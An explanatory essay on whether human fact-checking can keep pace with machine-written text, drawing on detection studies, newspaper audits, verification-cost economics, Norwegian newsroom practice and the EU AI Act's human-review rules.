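# Can people verify machine-written text at scale?

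## What checking a text involves and how much machine-written text there is

Verification is the work of establishing whether the claims in a text are true and whether its sources support them, whoever or whatever wrote it. Newspapers, encyclopedias and academic journals all do some of it, and they have traditionally relied on people to do it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, put that arrangement under strain. They write a passable article in seconds, and some of what they write consists of hallucinations: plausible statements that are false, or sources that do not exist. Whether people can check text at the rate machines now supply it depends on what a check consists of. Here is an invented paragraph of the kind a local paper might print:

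> The city council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library, which has lost a third of its visitors since 2019. "We can't keep heating an empty building," said council member Dana Ruiz. Closing the branch will save the city $400,000 a year. The decision is short-sighted and will hurt the families who most need a library.

At least seven things in it could be wrong. The day, the tally and the subject of the vote are easy to check because the council's minutes record all three, and anyone can look up whether Ruiz sits on the council. A checker can also confirm the drop in visitors if the library publishes its counts. The quotation is harder to check because, unless someone recorded the meeting, the checker has to call Ruiz or somebody who was in the room. The saving takes a phone call too. Nobody can verify today what a closure will save next year. A checker can verify that the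 city's budget office estimates $400,000, but the writer didn't say whose estimate it is, so the checker has to call to find out. The last sentence is an opinion, so no checker can mark it true or false, but a careful one would ask whether poorer families do use this branch more than others, because the opinion depends on that.

### The steps of a fact-check

Organisations differ in how formally they work, but a full check usually has six steps. First, the checker chooses a claim. With an hour to spare and seven claims to choose from, most would pick the quotation and the visitor numbers, where mistakes are more likely than in the tally. Deciding what to check when there is no time to check everything is called triage. Second, the checker splits the claim into parts. "Lost a third of its visitors since 2019" contains a number for 2019, a number for the latest year, a subtraction, and an assumption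 that the library counted people the same way both times. Third, the checker looks for evidence, which should come from the library's own annual returns and not from another newspaper that printed the same fraction. Fourth, the checker compares the claim with the evidence, which takes only a moment. If the returns show 90,000 visits in 2019 and 63,000 last year, the fall is 30%, a little less than a third.

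Deciding on a verdict takes longer. "Nearly a third" would be fair, and many editors would accept "a third". But if the branch closed for four months last year for roof repairs, the sentence is misleading even though the fraction is roughly right. Somebody has to judge that, and can't look up the answer in a database. Finally, a second person, normally an editor, reviews the evidence and verdict before publication.

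These steps take very different amounts of effort. Comparison takes almost no effort once the checker has the evidence. Finding the evidence can take two minutes, or two days if Ruiz does not ring back, and the review takes a second person's time on every check. An organisation's verification capacity, meaning the amount of text its checkers can check properly in a given time, therefore depends much more on how many claims need a phone call or a judgement than on how fast anybody reads.

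### What verification is not

People often confuse verification with three other jobs done on the same text. Copy-editing fixes spelling, grammar and house style, but a copy-editor can leave the library paragraph flawlessly written with the wrong tally in it. Judging quality means asking whether a piece is clear, original and worth printing, and a dull article can be entirely accurate. AI-text detection means judging whether a machine wrote the text. Larger organisations divide the work. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) credits four different people, one each for checking the essay, copy-editing it, reviewing the analysis code and giving editorial guidance.

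Detection causes the most confusion because it is quick and has become very good, but it addresses a different question, whether a machine wrote the text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, with a plain prompt and no web access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Its detection rate matched that of the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and was far higher than most readers'.

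Texts that a person and a model wrote together are harder to classify. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, from its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, no model in the full run labelled the prose correctly more than about 83% of the time. Part of the difficulty is deciding how much machine editing makes prose count as machine-written, and any statistic on "AI-written" text depends on that choice. The lightest machine edits in one of the researchers' collections change about 2% of the words, and they still count the result as machine prose, whereas Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once it passes a threshold.

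Even a perfect detector, run on the library paragraph, would not show whether the tally and the quotation were accurate. Checkers can also settle whether a claim is true without establishing whether AI helped produce it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collects 112 articles from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, that each raised the possibility that AI had played a part in the claim being checked. Only some established that it had. Another 13 said it "almost certainly" had, or something close to that, and the rest used weaker language or did not assess the question. Provenance standards such as C2PA, which attach a signed record of origin to a file, also leave accuracy unchecked. *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) relays a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that such a record proves who signed the file but not that its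 contents are true.

### How much machine-written text there is

Detectors are the right tool for counting machine-written text. The most detailed count for newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025 and ran each one through the detector Pangram. It labelled 5.2% AI-generated, 3.9% mixed and the rest human-written, so 9.1% showed some machine writing. False positives, meaning human articles wrongly flagged, cannot account for much of that, because Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, but a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles.

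The share varied widely. It was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. In the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged opinion pieces 6.4 times as often as news. Most of the writers of those flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, whose drafts come from outside the newsroom. Readers had little chance of knowing about the AI use. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. More than nine in ten of those newspapers had no public policy on AI use.

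The 9.1% measures AI use, not error, so it includes weather reports that a model assembled from correct data and leaves out inaccurate articles written without AI. To study errors, the researchers checked a much smaller sample of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

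Despite this big difference, an editor who checked only the articles the detector flagged as AI-generated would miss about two thirds of those with a false claim. In every 1,000 articles from the audit, about 52 were AI-generated, 909 were human-written, and 39 were mixed, which the error check left out. At the rates above, about 21 of the AI-generated articles and 45 of the human-written ones would contain a false claim. The samples are small, and the rate of five in a hundred for human-written articles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the exact split is unreliable. Even at 2%, though, people would have written close to half of the faulty articles.

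There are few newer figures for newspapers. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), the change log of the same project's website, records new articles up to June 12, 2026 and a newer version of Pangram, but no new overall share. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 1,000 American news and opinion articles from November 10 and 11, 2026, and Pangram labelled 188 of them AI. They assembled the set to compare detectors and describe no sampling that would make it representative of the press, so the result doesn't show that the share has doubled since 2025. The detectors also disagreed more on these recent articles. Of the 188, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78% and Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95%.

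Estimates of how much of the wider web is machine-written range from 10% to about 50%, largely because they count different things. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and corrected for the detectors' false positives and false negatives. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the previous two years. Bestvater and colleagues, using the same archive and one of the same detectors, put the share of English-language pages at only 10% in July 2026. The likely reasons for the gap are the correction for error and a different threshold for how much AI editing counts. Language cannot explain it, since Visokay and colleagues find more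 AI text in English than in other languages.

Both of those totals include many pages older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues, in an essay published by Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, Pew could find a date on only 10% to 15% of pages, and those are not a random subset. The share is higher still for new articles and listicles. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the marketing agency Graphite, in which mainly AI-generated pieces reached 48% within two years of ChatGPT's release and have hovered around half since early 2025. Even with that plateau, the total can keep rising as new pages replace old ones.

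Editors have to check much less machine-written text than the totals suggest. Visokay and colleagues trace about four-fifths of the growth to the least connected sites, such as those of a French roofing contractor and a Louisville dog-walking service, which no newsroom has to check. The text sent to editors is a greater concern. Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports that 48% of the releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026, roughly double the share a year earlier. The count comes from Pangram Labs, which sells the detector.

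Material of this kind can end up in articles that people write. Russell and colleagues describe a *Calexico Chronicle* article that Pangram labelled human-written but that contained an AI-generated quotation, which the reporter had probably received from someone else. Ruiz's remark about heating an empty building could have started the same way. A phone call might confirm that Ruiz issued the remark and stands by it, and the quotation would then pass verification however a detector classified it.

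The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes an investigation by the news site Futurism into a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications and run thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. The company later admitted that the bylines did not identify real people. It deleted dozens of profiles and articles but continued to publish AI-generated stories, some signed "editorial team".

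### Scalable oversight and the four views

AI safety researchers have a problem much like the editor's. Scalable oversight is their name for methods meant to let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that the judge will see a flaw more easily once an opponent has pointed it out.

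There are roughly four views on whether human checking can still work. Some hold that machines produce text faster than people can check it, because verifying a claim takes so much more effort than generating one, an argument that Loth and colleagues take from the researcher Ferrara. Others think editors can still check every item if they stick to subjects they know. A third group would have machines do most of the checking while people supervise them. A fourth would first limit how much text a publication accepts, because no way of checking can keep up with an endlessly growing volume.

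## The argument that checking cannot keep pace with production

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it, a claim now known as Brandolini's law. In an example about climate change published by the University of Sydney (2022), the writer can utter three falsehoods in under seven seconds but needs about 15 minutes to explain what is wrong with them. That ratio of roughly 130 to one is well above Brandolini's factor of ten, which nobody measured. *Brandolini's Law*, from the newsletter Effectiviology, treats the law as a general observation with exceptions and argues for the weaker statement that nonsense often takes more energy to refute than to create.

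An editor checking AI output is in a worse position than someone refuting a climate myth, who at least knows that the myth is false. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh compares the task to supervising a fast, polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice. In a passage that Wilkins quotes in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (2026), she adds that checkers can't tell in advance whether there is a mistake, what kind it is or which sentence it is in, so they have no obvious point at which to stop. Checking also has to be repeated. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author sets out an argument in a research paper once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to work through it again.

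Language models reduce one side of Brandolini's ratio, the effort needed to produce nonsense. In 2013, writing ten times as much of it took ten times as many hours. A model can now produce the extra text with almost no effort, but phoning the council member to check a claim takes as long as it did then. Even when a machine does the checking too, *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that a check can cost over 100 times as much as the text for the cheapest models. A reporter who uses a model in good faith also adds to the text that needs checking.

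### Two costs that move at different speeds

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this into an economic model. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and their working paper concerns the whole economy, but a newsroom fits into it easily. Every task in the model has two costs. In simplified form they are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

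cost to verify = expert's wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is lower than the wage it would pay a person. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is lower than its verification budget, the most it will pay to check that task.

Unusually, Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait to find out whether the work was right, not only the minutes spent reading it, because whoever approves it is answerable for it until the outcome is known. A compiler rejects faulty code in milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. In the library paragraph, a reader can confirm the 7–2 vote in the council's minutes the same afternoon, but nobody will know for a year or more whether closing the branch saves $400,000.

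The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably check. Suppose a newspaper runs ten kinds of article. Machines can cheaply write eight of them, and the editors can afford to check five, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The gap understates the danger if only people can write one of the five checkable kinds, because then four machine-written kinds go out unchecked, or 0.4 of all ten. Catalini and colleagues also note that the risk comes from work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and that the gap only roughly measures how much of this work there is.

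As computing power grows, the first cost falls towards zero for every task, so machines can eventually do all ten kinds of article. The second cost depends on people, so more computing power doesn't reduce it. It may even rise, because machines take over the junior work that teaches people to check. Hiring better experts may not help much either. In this model, an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast, but if that expert earns more than twice the wage, each check costs more.

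### Why firms release work they have not checked

In the model, a firm often publishes work it can't afford to check instead of withholding it, because it bears only part of the damage from its mistakes. It chooses the verification budget that minimises its spending on checking plus its own share of the damage from unchecked errors. If that share is zero, it spends as little as possible on checking.

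Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a check costs $30 an article and catches every error, and four articles in a hundred contain an error that does $2,000 of harm to the people it concerns or to readers who act on it. The expected harm is $80 an article, so checking is worth the cost for society as a whole. But if the publisher bears only a tenth of the harm, through corrections and cancelled subscriptions, its expected loss is $8 an article, and it saves $22 by not checking. Over 1,000 unchecked articles, the publisher is $22,000 better off and other people are $72,000 worse off.

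Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" because unchecked work looks like good work until the error surfaces. They expect competition to make it worse because buyers can't easily tell checked output from unchecked, so careful firms lose business to cheaper ones. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray says something like this already happens with software, where reviewers can't audit all the code that machines produce and it often ships anyway. The model's remedy is to make firms pay for more of the damage through legal liability or insurance. In the example, checking starts to pay once the publisher bears more than $30 of the $80.

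Employees face a similar choice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI system and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A small change in the worker's or the system's ability can abruptly change which option is best for the worker. If that is right, people in a newsroom who had been checking a model's work might suddenly stop when a slightly better model arrives, rather than gradually check less.

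### What four checkers can cover

The argument can start from simple arithmetic. Four checkers who each have six hours a day for checking have 1,440 minutes between them. At 15 minutes an item, they can check 96 items a day. If more arrive, they have to skip some or hurry.

| Items arriving per day | Share they can check at 15 minutes each | Time per item if they check everything | Checkers needed for 15 minutes each |
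|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 200 | 48% | 7.2 minutes | 9 |
| 2,000 | 4.8% | 43 seconds | 84 |

The British magazine Prospect suggests printing out an article, highlighting every name, date, number, spelling and quotation, and marking each one off as you check it. Few people could do that for a full-length feature in fifteen minutes. In 43 seconds, a checker can read the library paragraph twice and perhaps look up the tally, but doesn't have time to phone Dana Ruiz.

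A writer with a language model can go from 200 items to 2,000 in an afternoon, and the last column shows that the desk would have to hire 75 more people to keep up. Those people would also need specialist knowledge. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that organisations can't just rely on a pool of general reviewers, because spotting a made-up drug dose takes a physician and spotting a made-up legal citation takes a lawyer. Unless the publication limits what it accepts, the number of properly checked items stays at 96 however many arrive. *NOVA* (2026) derives a similar result for AI systems that search for new knowledge: when checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating one, the pace of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates the system can check.

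### How far screening can stretch the checkers

No sensible desk would pick its 96 items at random. It would glance at all 2,000 and check the ones that looked doubtful. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much such a glance can help. The set-up has four quantities:

- K is the number of items that get a quick look.
- B is the number that get a full check.
- p is the share of items worth checking, meaning that a full check would tell the checker something useful.
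- J is how much the quick look reveals about which items those are. The unit is the bit, the information in one fair coin toss, and a useless screen scores zero.

Lei You assumes that the items are independent of one another, that they arrive in one batch, that each full check reveals whether the item was worth checking, and that nobody is trying to fool the screen. The hit rate is the share of full checks that land on an item worth checking. Whatever rule the desk uses to pick items from the quick look, its expected hit rate can't exceed

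p + 0.59 × √(J × K ÷ B).

Multiplying this by the number of full checks and by the information each useful check yields gives a limit on how much the whole desk can learn. The first term is what random picking would achieve, and the second is the most that screening can add. Because of the square root, a screen four times as informative at most doubles the second term.

The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues supplies realistic numbers. Here an article is "worth checking" if it contains a false claim, and the quick look is an AI-text detector. In the audit, roughly one article in twenty was labelled AI-generated, and 41% of those contained a false claim, compared with 5% of those labelled human-written. At these rates, about 7% of all articles contain a false claim, and the detector's J is about 0.04 bits, compared with about 0.36 for a perfect screen.

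If the desk checked 96 of the 2,000 articles at random, it would find about 7 of the 140 faulty ones. Under the formula, the most it could find is 58. The detector would flag about 108 articles, so the desk could use all 96 checks on flagged ones and find about 39 faulty articles. That is more than five times as many as random picking would find, even though the detector does not test whether articles are true. About 100 faulty articles would still get through.

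If 20,000 articles arrive, the formula no longer rules anything out, since it would allow all 96 checks to succeed. But the detector flags about 1,080 articles and doesn't show which are worst, so the desk still finds about 39 of the 1,400 faulty ones.

Lei You proves a general version of this. When the desk can check only a tiny fraction of what arrives, the benefit of screening depends on whether a few items stand out far from the rest. If suspicion scores follow a bell curve and the screen is weak, going from 2,000 items to 20,000 increases the benefit of screening by only about 40%. The gain is larger if some items stand out much more sharply. An article that cites a nonexistent hospital might stand out, but a fluent article with the wrong year probably won't, and language models are good at producing fluent articles with small errors. Lei You derives the limit for a setting without adversaries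 and warns that producers can craft items whose surface features mimic truth, which would make screening harder.

### Whether all text needs checking

The screening result also exposes a weakness in the argument, because the desk's workload depends on the number of items worth checking, which can be much smaller than the number that arrive. If 140 of 2,000 articles were faulty, a perfect screen would let four people find 96 of them and six people find them all. The table of arriving items makes the desk's task look impossible because it assumes that every item needs a 15-minute check.

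Most of the recent growth in machine-written web text is on the obscure sites that Visokay and colleagues describe, and editors don't need to spend any time on it. Catalini and colleagues regard sampling and triage as inevitable, and expect expert checkers to end up in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medicine and finance.

Brandolini's law is also about refutation, which is more than an editor usually has to do. Somebody refuting the claim that closing the library will save $400,000 has to find the real figure and explain it. An editor who wants to keep the claim out of the paper only has to notice that it has no source, ask the writer for one, and cut the sentence if none arrives by the deadline. Some true and useful sentences will be cut too, but cutting takes seconds and leaves the work of finding evidence to the writer. A fact-checker doesn't have this option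 when thousands of people have already read a false story.

People can also share the results of checks. In Lei You's model, every result is public and free for anyone to use, so a check on a press release would serve every newspaper that received it. Sharing helps with claims that many outlets repeat, but it does little for claims about the Elm Street library, which perhaps only one newspaper will ever write about.

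These replies make the problem smaller, but they don't remove it for text that a publication prints under its own name. A newspaper can ignore a dog-walking service's blog, but to decide which of its own articles are safe to leave unchecked, it needs a better screen than any AI-text detector.

### Whether the cost of checking is fixed

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the Catalini paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". The paper makes a weaker claim. In its formula, the cost to verify falls when the truth comes out sooner or the checker has more experience, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in both. If the council posted video of its meetings, the same person could check Ruiz's quotation in two minutes instead of making a phone call and waiting an afternoon.

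Some kinds of work are much easier to check than to produce. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the result. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work is easy to check, and they include mathematical proofs in that category. A few claims in news, such as the council tally, are also easy to check, but many are not.

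A check can also be quick because it rules out very little. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a quick test that an answer must pass, a full recomputation and a superficial plausibility check, and argues that each gives a different kind of evidence. For the fall in library visitors, a checker could confirm that the library publishes annual returns, redo the subtraction from those returns, or decide that a third sounds plausible. Only redoing the subtraction would catch a wrong fraction. Figures for how quickly people can check a text mean little unless we know which of these checks they did.

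The more serious challenge to this argument is that machines can also check text. Catalini and colleagues account for this by setting the cost to verify at the human cost or the machine cost, whichever is lower. The machine cost falls as computing power grows, just as the cost to automate does, so the gap that was supposed to widen should close. They reply that it only appears to close, because a checking model trained on the same material as the writing model will tend to accept the same plausible falsehoods.

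A machine checker's usefulness depends on how many blind spots it shares with the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model puts a false claim into 50 of every 1,000 articles. A checker that misses one error in ten, independently of the writer, leaves 5. A checker that shares the writer's blind spot on half of the 50 leaves at least 25, and the publisher may believe the articles are clean. Catalini and colleagues represent this problem with a penalty that they set at "much greater than 1" but do not estimate, although their pessimism about machine checking rests on it. The penalty probably differs a lot between a checker that relies on what it learned in training and one that consults a source, such as the council's minutes.

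### Which parts of the model anyone has measured

The paper contains no data on its central quantities. Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and they only sketch the parts about machine checking and firms' incentives, which they leave for a later version to treat in full. The widening gap also follows from their assumptions. They divide one cost by computing power but not the other, so more computing power has to widen the gap until they let machines check.

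The evidence cited alongside the model is mostly about production. Murray relays the researchers' figure that AI tools went from solving 4.4% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, to 71.7% within a year. That shows how quickly machines improved at writing code, but not whether checking the code became slower or more expensive. The paper also cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. That fits the worry about future checkers, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check.

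Catalini and colleagues describe their predictions as testable, and an ordinary study could test them in publishing. It would need several years of records from one publication, showing how long staff spent checking each article and what errors readers or later audits found, both before and after the publication began using machine checkers.

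## The argument for an editor who checks every item

The four checkers in the earlier example have no prior knowledge of the texts they check. A reporter who checks a machine's summary of her own story already knows the material, and some editors think this makes human checking practical. Christoph Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, collected evidence for this view from three Norwegian news organisations: Schibsted Media, which owns the country's largest newspaper, VG; the regional daily Bergens Tidende, also a Schibsted paper; and Fjell-Ljom, a small paper in Røros. He asked them what it takes to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve a machine's output before it takes effect. Nobody had measured this, so his figures are estimates. Trattner discloses ties to all three organisations. Schibsted Media and Bergens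 Tidende help fund the research centre he directs, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

Finding the evidence is the slow part of a fact-check, and a reporter who has spent a day on the Elm Street library has already done it. She has read the minutes, requested the visitor counts and phoned Dana Ruiz. If a model then condenses her story and wrongly gives the vote as 7–3, she notices as she reads. Anyone else would have to open the minutes first. The newspaper still pays for the time she spent finding the evidence, but it would have paid for that anyway to get the story.

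### What a check takes in Norway

At VG, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks each suggestion before a journalist sees it, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks what is left, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. If VG's own rate is close to the average, and the first model tries again after each rejection, the second model rejects about 40 suggestions a day that a journalist would otherwise have to read. The rejection rate doesn't show how many bad suggestions the second model let through. According to a description published by OpenAI, a person also reviews every suggestion from VG's Buddy Reader, a tool that offers journalists better headlines, grammar corrections, fact boxes and quizzes, before the paper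 uses it.

At the newspaper Bergens Tidende, we can compare checking AI text with writing it by hand. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and the newspaper does not currently let AI write them. A model only writes a short version of the finished story, which the reporter has to check before an editor checks it too. The totals below add up the development editor's estimates, given to Trattner, for each check and for writing a short version by hand.

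| | AI writes the short version | The reporter writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter's time | a few seconds to 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Editor's check | 1 to 2 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes, if the editor checks it |
| Total | about 1 to 4 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes without the editor's check, 4 to 7 with it |

Trattner compares the time a reporter spends checking a short version with the time the reporter would spend writing it, and by that measure the model clearly saves time. But the reporter's and editor's checks together can take four minutes, about as long as writing the short version by hand. Whether the newspaper saves time then depends on whether the editor would also check a handwritten version. Editors normally read what they publish, whoever wrote it, so the editor's extra minute or two is probably needed either way and doesn't change the saving. In that case a typical short version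 saves about three minutes, or a little under an hour a day for the whole newsroom. If the editor would publish a handwritten version without checking it, the typical saving falls by half, and the newspaper loses time when a short version is easy to write but slow to check.

Without the model, the paper might not print short versions of many of these stories. In that case, the checks would not replace any writing. They would add between 15 and 80 minutes of work a day, and readers would get summaries they would not otherwise have had.

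The development editor guesses that about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. He wrote that hallucinations "almost never" occur. At that rate, the reporters have to catch roughly 600 flawed summaries a year. Bergens Tidende knows of no critical mistake it has published this way, but some may have gone unnoticed.

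This check is unlikely to catch errors in the reporter's own story, because she compares the summary with that story. If she wrote 7–2 in her notes when the vote was 6–3, the summary will repeat the mistake and she will approve it. An editor could find it by opening the meeting minutes, but that would probably take longer than a minute or two.

### When the checker did not do the work

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. The development editor at Bergens Tidende said "almost never", but only about summaries of a story that the reporter has just finished. To explain the difference, Trattner suggests that models may make fewer mistakes on such a limited task, or that reporters may notice mistakes sooner because they know the story. Trattner can't tell how much each explanation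 contributes.

Fjell-Ljom has tried AI on a wider range of tasks, and its editors have seen more kinds of error. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test"), Liv Maren Mæhre Vold and a colleague (2026) describe using models since January on hundreds of jobs, including document summaries, rewritten press releases and draft stories. The models invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, and stated conclusions more confidently than the sources justified. Several times, a summary of meeting minutes contained quotations although the minutes had none, and while the content of these quotations was not exactly wrong, nobody had said them.

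That error would be hard to see for someone who had neither attended the meeting nor read the minutes, because the content fits. Someone who had just written a story from the minutes would probably wonder where the quotation came from. Fjell-Ljom reduced the problem by having the model check the quotations in its own answer. Vold reports that errors arose where the task was unclear, where the model had too little context, or where nobody had decided when a person must check. The paper now has a person make the final decision whenever a task needs journalistic judgement or an assessment of sources, or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

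Trattner also cites two surveys in which office workers describe a much heavier burden. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. Researchers at BetterUp and Stanford surveyed 1,150 American employees, who reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece of "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. Trattner argues that the burden is heavier because in an office the check often falls to a colleague who first has to find out what a right answer would look like.

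That may well be true, but the surveys are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Losing 40% of a saving still leaves 60% of it. The two hours are the time spent on a document that has already turned out to be bad, while the minute or two at Bergens Tidende is the time spent looking at any short version, and nine in ten of those need no fix. A fair comparison would need the average time office workers spend checking all the AI work they receive, good and bad.

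Some journalists know the source document but have not done the reporting behind it. Nick Lichtenberg of the business magazine Fortune often uploads press releases or analysts' notes to AI tools, which draft articles for him to edit. On one Wednesday in February he produced seven, according to The Currency's *An AI upheaval is coming for media*. He chose the documents, so he can quickly see whether a draft matches them. Checking whether a press release is accurate takes longer. Seven stories in an eight-hour day leave a little over an hour for each, enough for a phone call or two.

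The business site Quartz leaves much less time. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles on October 8, 2026 under a single byline, Cris Tolomia. He puts the total at around 20,000 words a day, most of it rewritten from other sources with what appears to be heavy use of AI. Over eight hours, 52 articles leave about nine minutes each to find the source and to produce, check and publish the text. A 15-minute check of every article would take 13 hours. The subjects that day included dog breeds, the energy sector, drug research and cybersecurity, so Tolomia can't have known most of them the way a Bergen reporter knows her own story. Tolomia may also have few colleagues to ask, since Futurism's *The Spanfeller Touch* (2025) reports that Quartz lost almost all its staff around the time of its sale to the software company Redbrick.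 These figures don't show how many of the articles contain mistakes, but one person could not have checked them all properly in the time.

The Daily Beast, an American news site, had a model write "cheats", news summaries of about 150 words that are much closer to Bergens Tidende's short versions. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the site's guardrails, so being short does not by itself make a text safe. The site's cheats began as a digest of other outlets' news, and an editor who approves a summary of another outlet's story has no notes of her own to compare it with. If editors in the trial were also approving summaries of other outlets' stories, the error fits Trattner's explanation. But a single error can't establish a rate, so the case is only weak evidence that Bergens Tidende's arrangement is safer.

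### Why the arrangement is hard to expand

Summaries are easy to check at Bergens Tidende partly because the reporter knows the story, and partly because the model works from one finished article, so there is a single text to compare the summary with. Every summary also needs a story that a person has reported, so the number of summaries can't grow faster than the reporting, and each one comes with a reporter who can check it.

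This answers the argument about volume only for publishers that give up most of the extra volume, as some do. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer* uses an AI "rewrite desk" to help produce stories. Leila Atassi, the editor who runs the experiment, says in the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters write as many stories per week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting in the field. If she is right, the reporters may also be better prepared to check the drafts. But a competitor can use the time saved to publish more articles, as Quartz appears to have done, and readers can't easily tell which kind of publisher they are reading.

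VG itself does not have a person check everything before publication. The media journalist Ulrike Langer describes VGX, an experimental VG news app in which AI agents write the text around the clock with no editors on shift. VG's editor-in-chief, Gard Steiro, has shown other newsroom leaders a list of the app's errors, one of which named the Swedish king as Norway's head of state. Any VG journalist would have caught that at a glance. One part of the app has already moved to VG's main product, where it gives returning readers a personalised summary of what has changed since their last visit. If each reader gets a different summary, no editor can read every version before it goes out.

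Other Norwegian newsrooms may be less careful than the three that Trattner asked. Silvola (2026), in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* ("The AI mentors have passed 60 newsrooms"), interviewed Håvard Wannebo, who spent a year advising local papers on AI and acknowledges that he has seen serious lapses. In a survey by researchers at Høyskolen Kristiania, a Norwegian university college, 75% of editors but only 58% of journalists said that their workplace had guidelines on AI. Wannebo thinks the share of people who don't know of any guidelines is considerably higher at local papers. Silvola (2026), in *Opplever ofte at ingen i redaksjonen vet* ("Often finds that nobody in the newsroom knows"), reports that in small newsrooms, many of them owned by large groups, he very often finds that nobody knows whether guidelines exist. An editor may therefore believe that a person checks every item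 when the reporters have never heard of the rule.

### What counts as human review in European law

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires publishers to label text that AI has generated or manipulated if the text informs the public on a matter of public interest. Publishers are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

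The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated July 20, set out how it reads those words. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In the Commission's reading:

- Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. At a minimum, they must fact-check its accuracy.
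- Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, such as whether its sources are trustworthy.
- Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The public should be able to find out easily who holds it and how to contact them.

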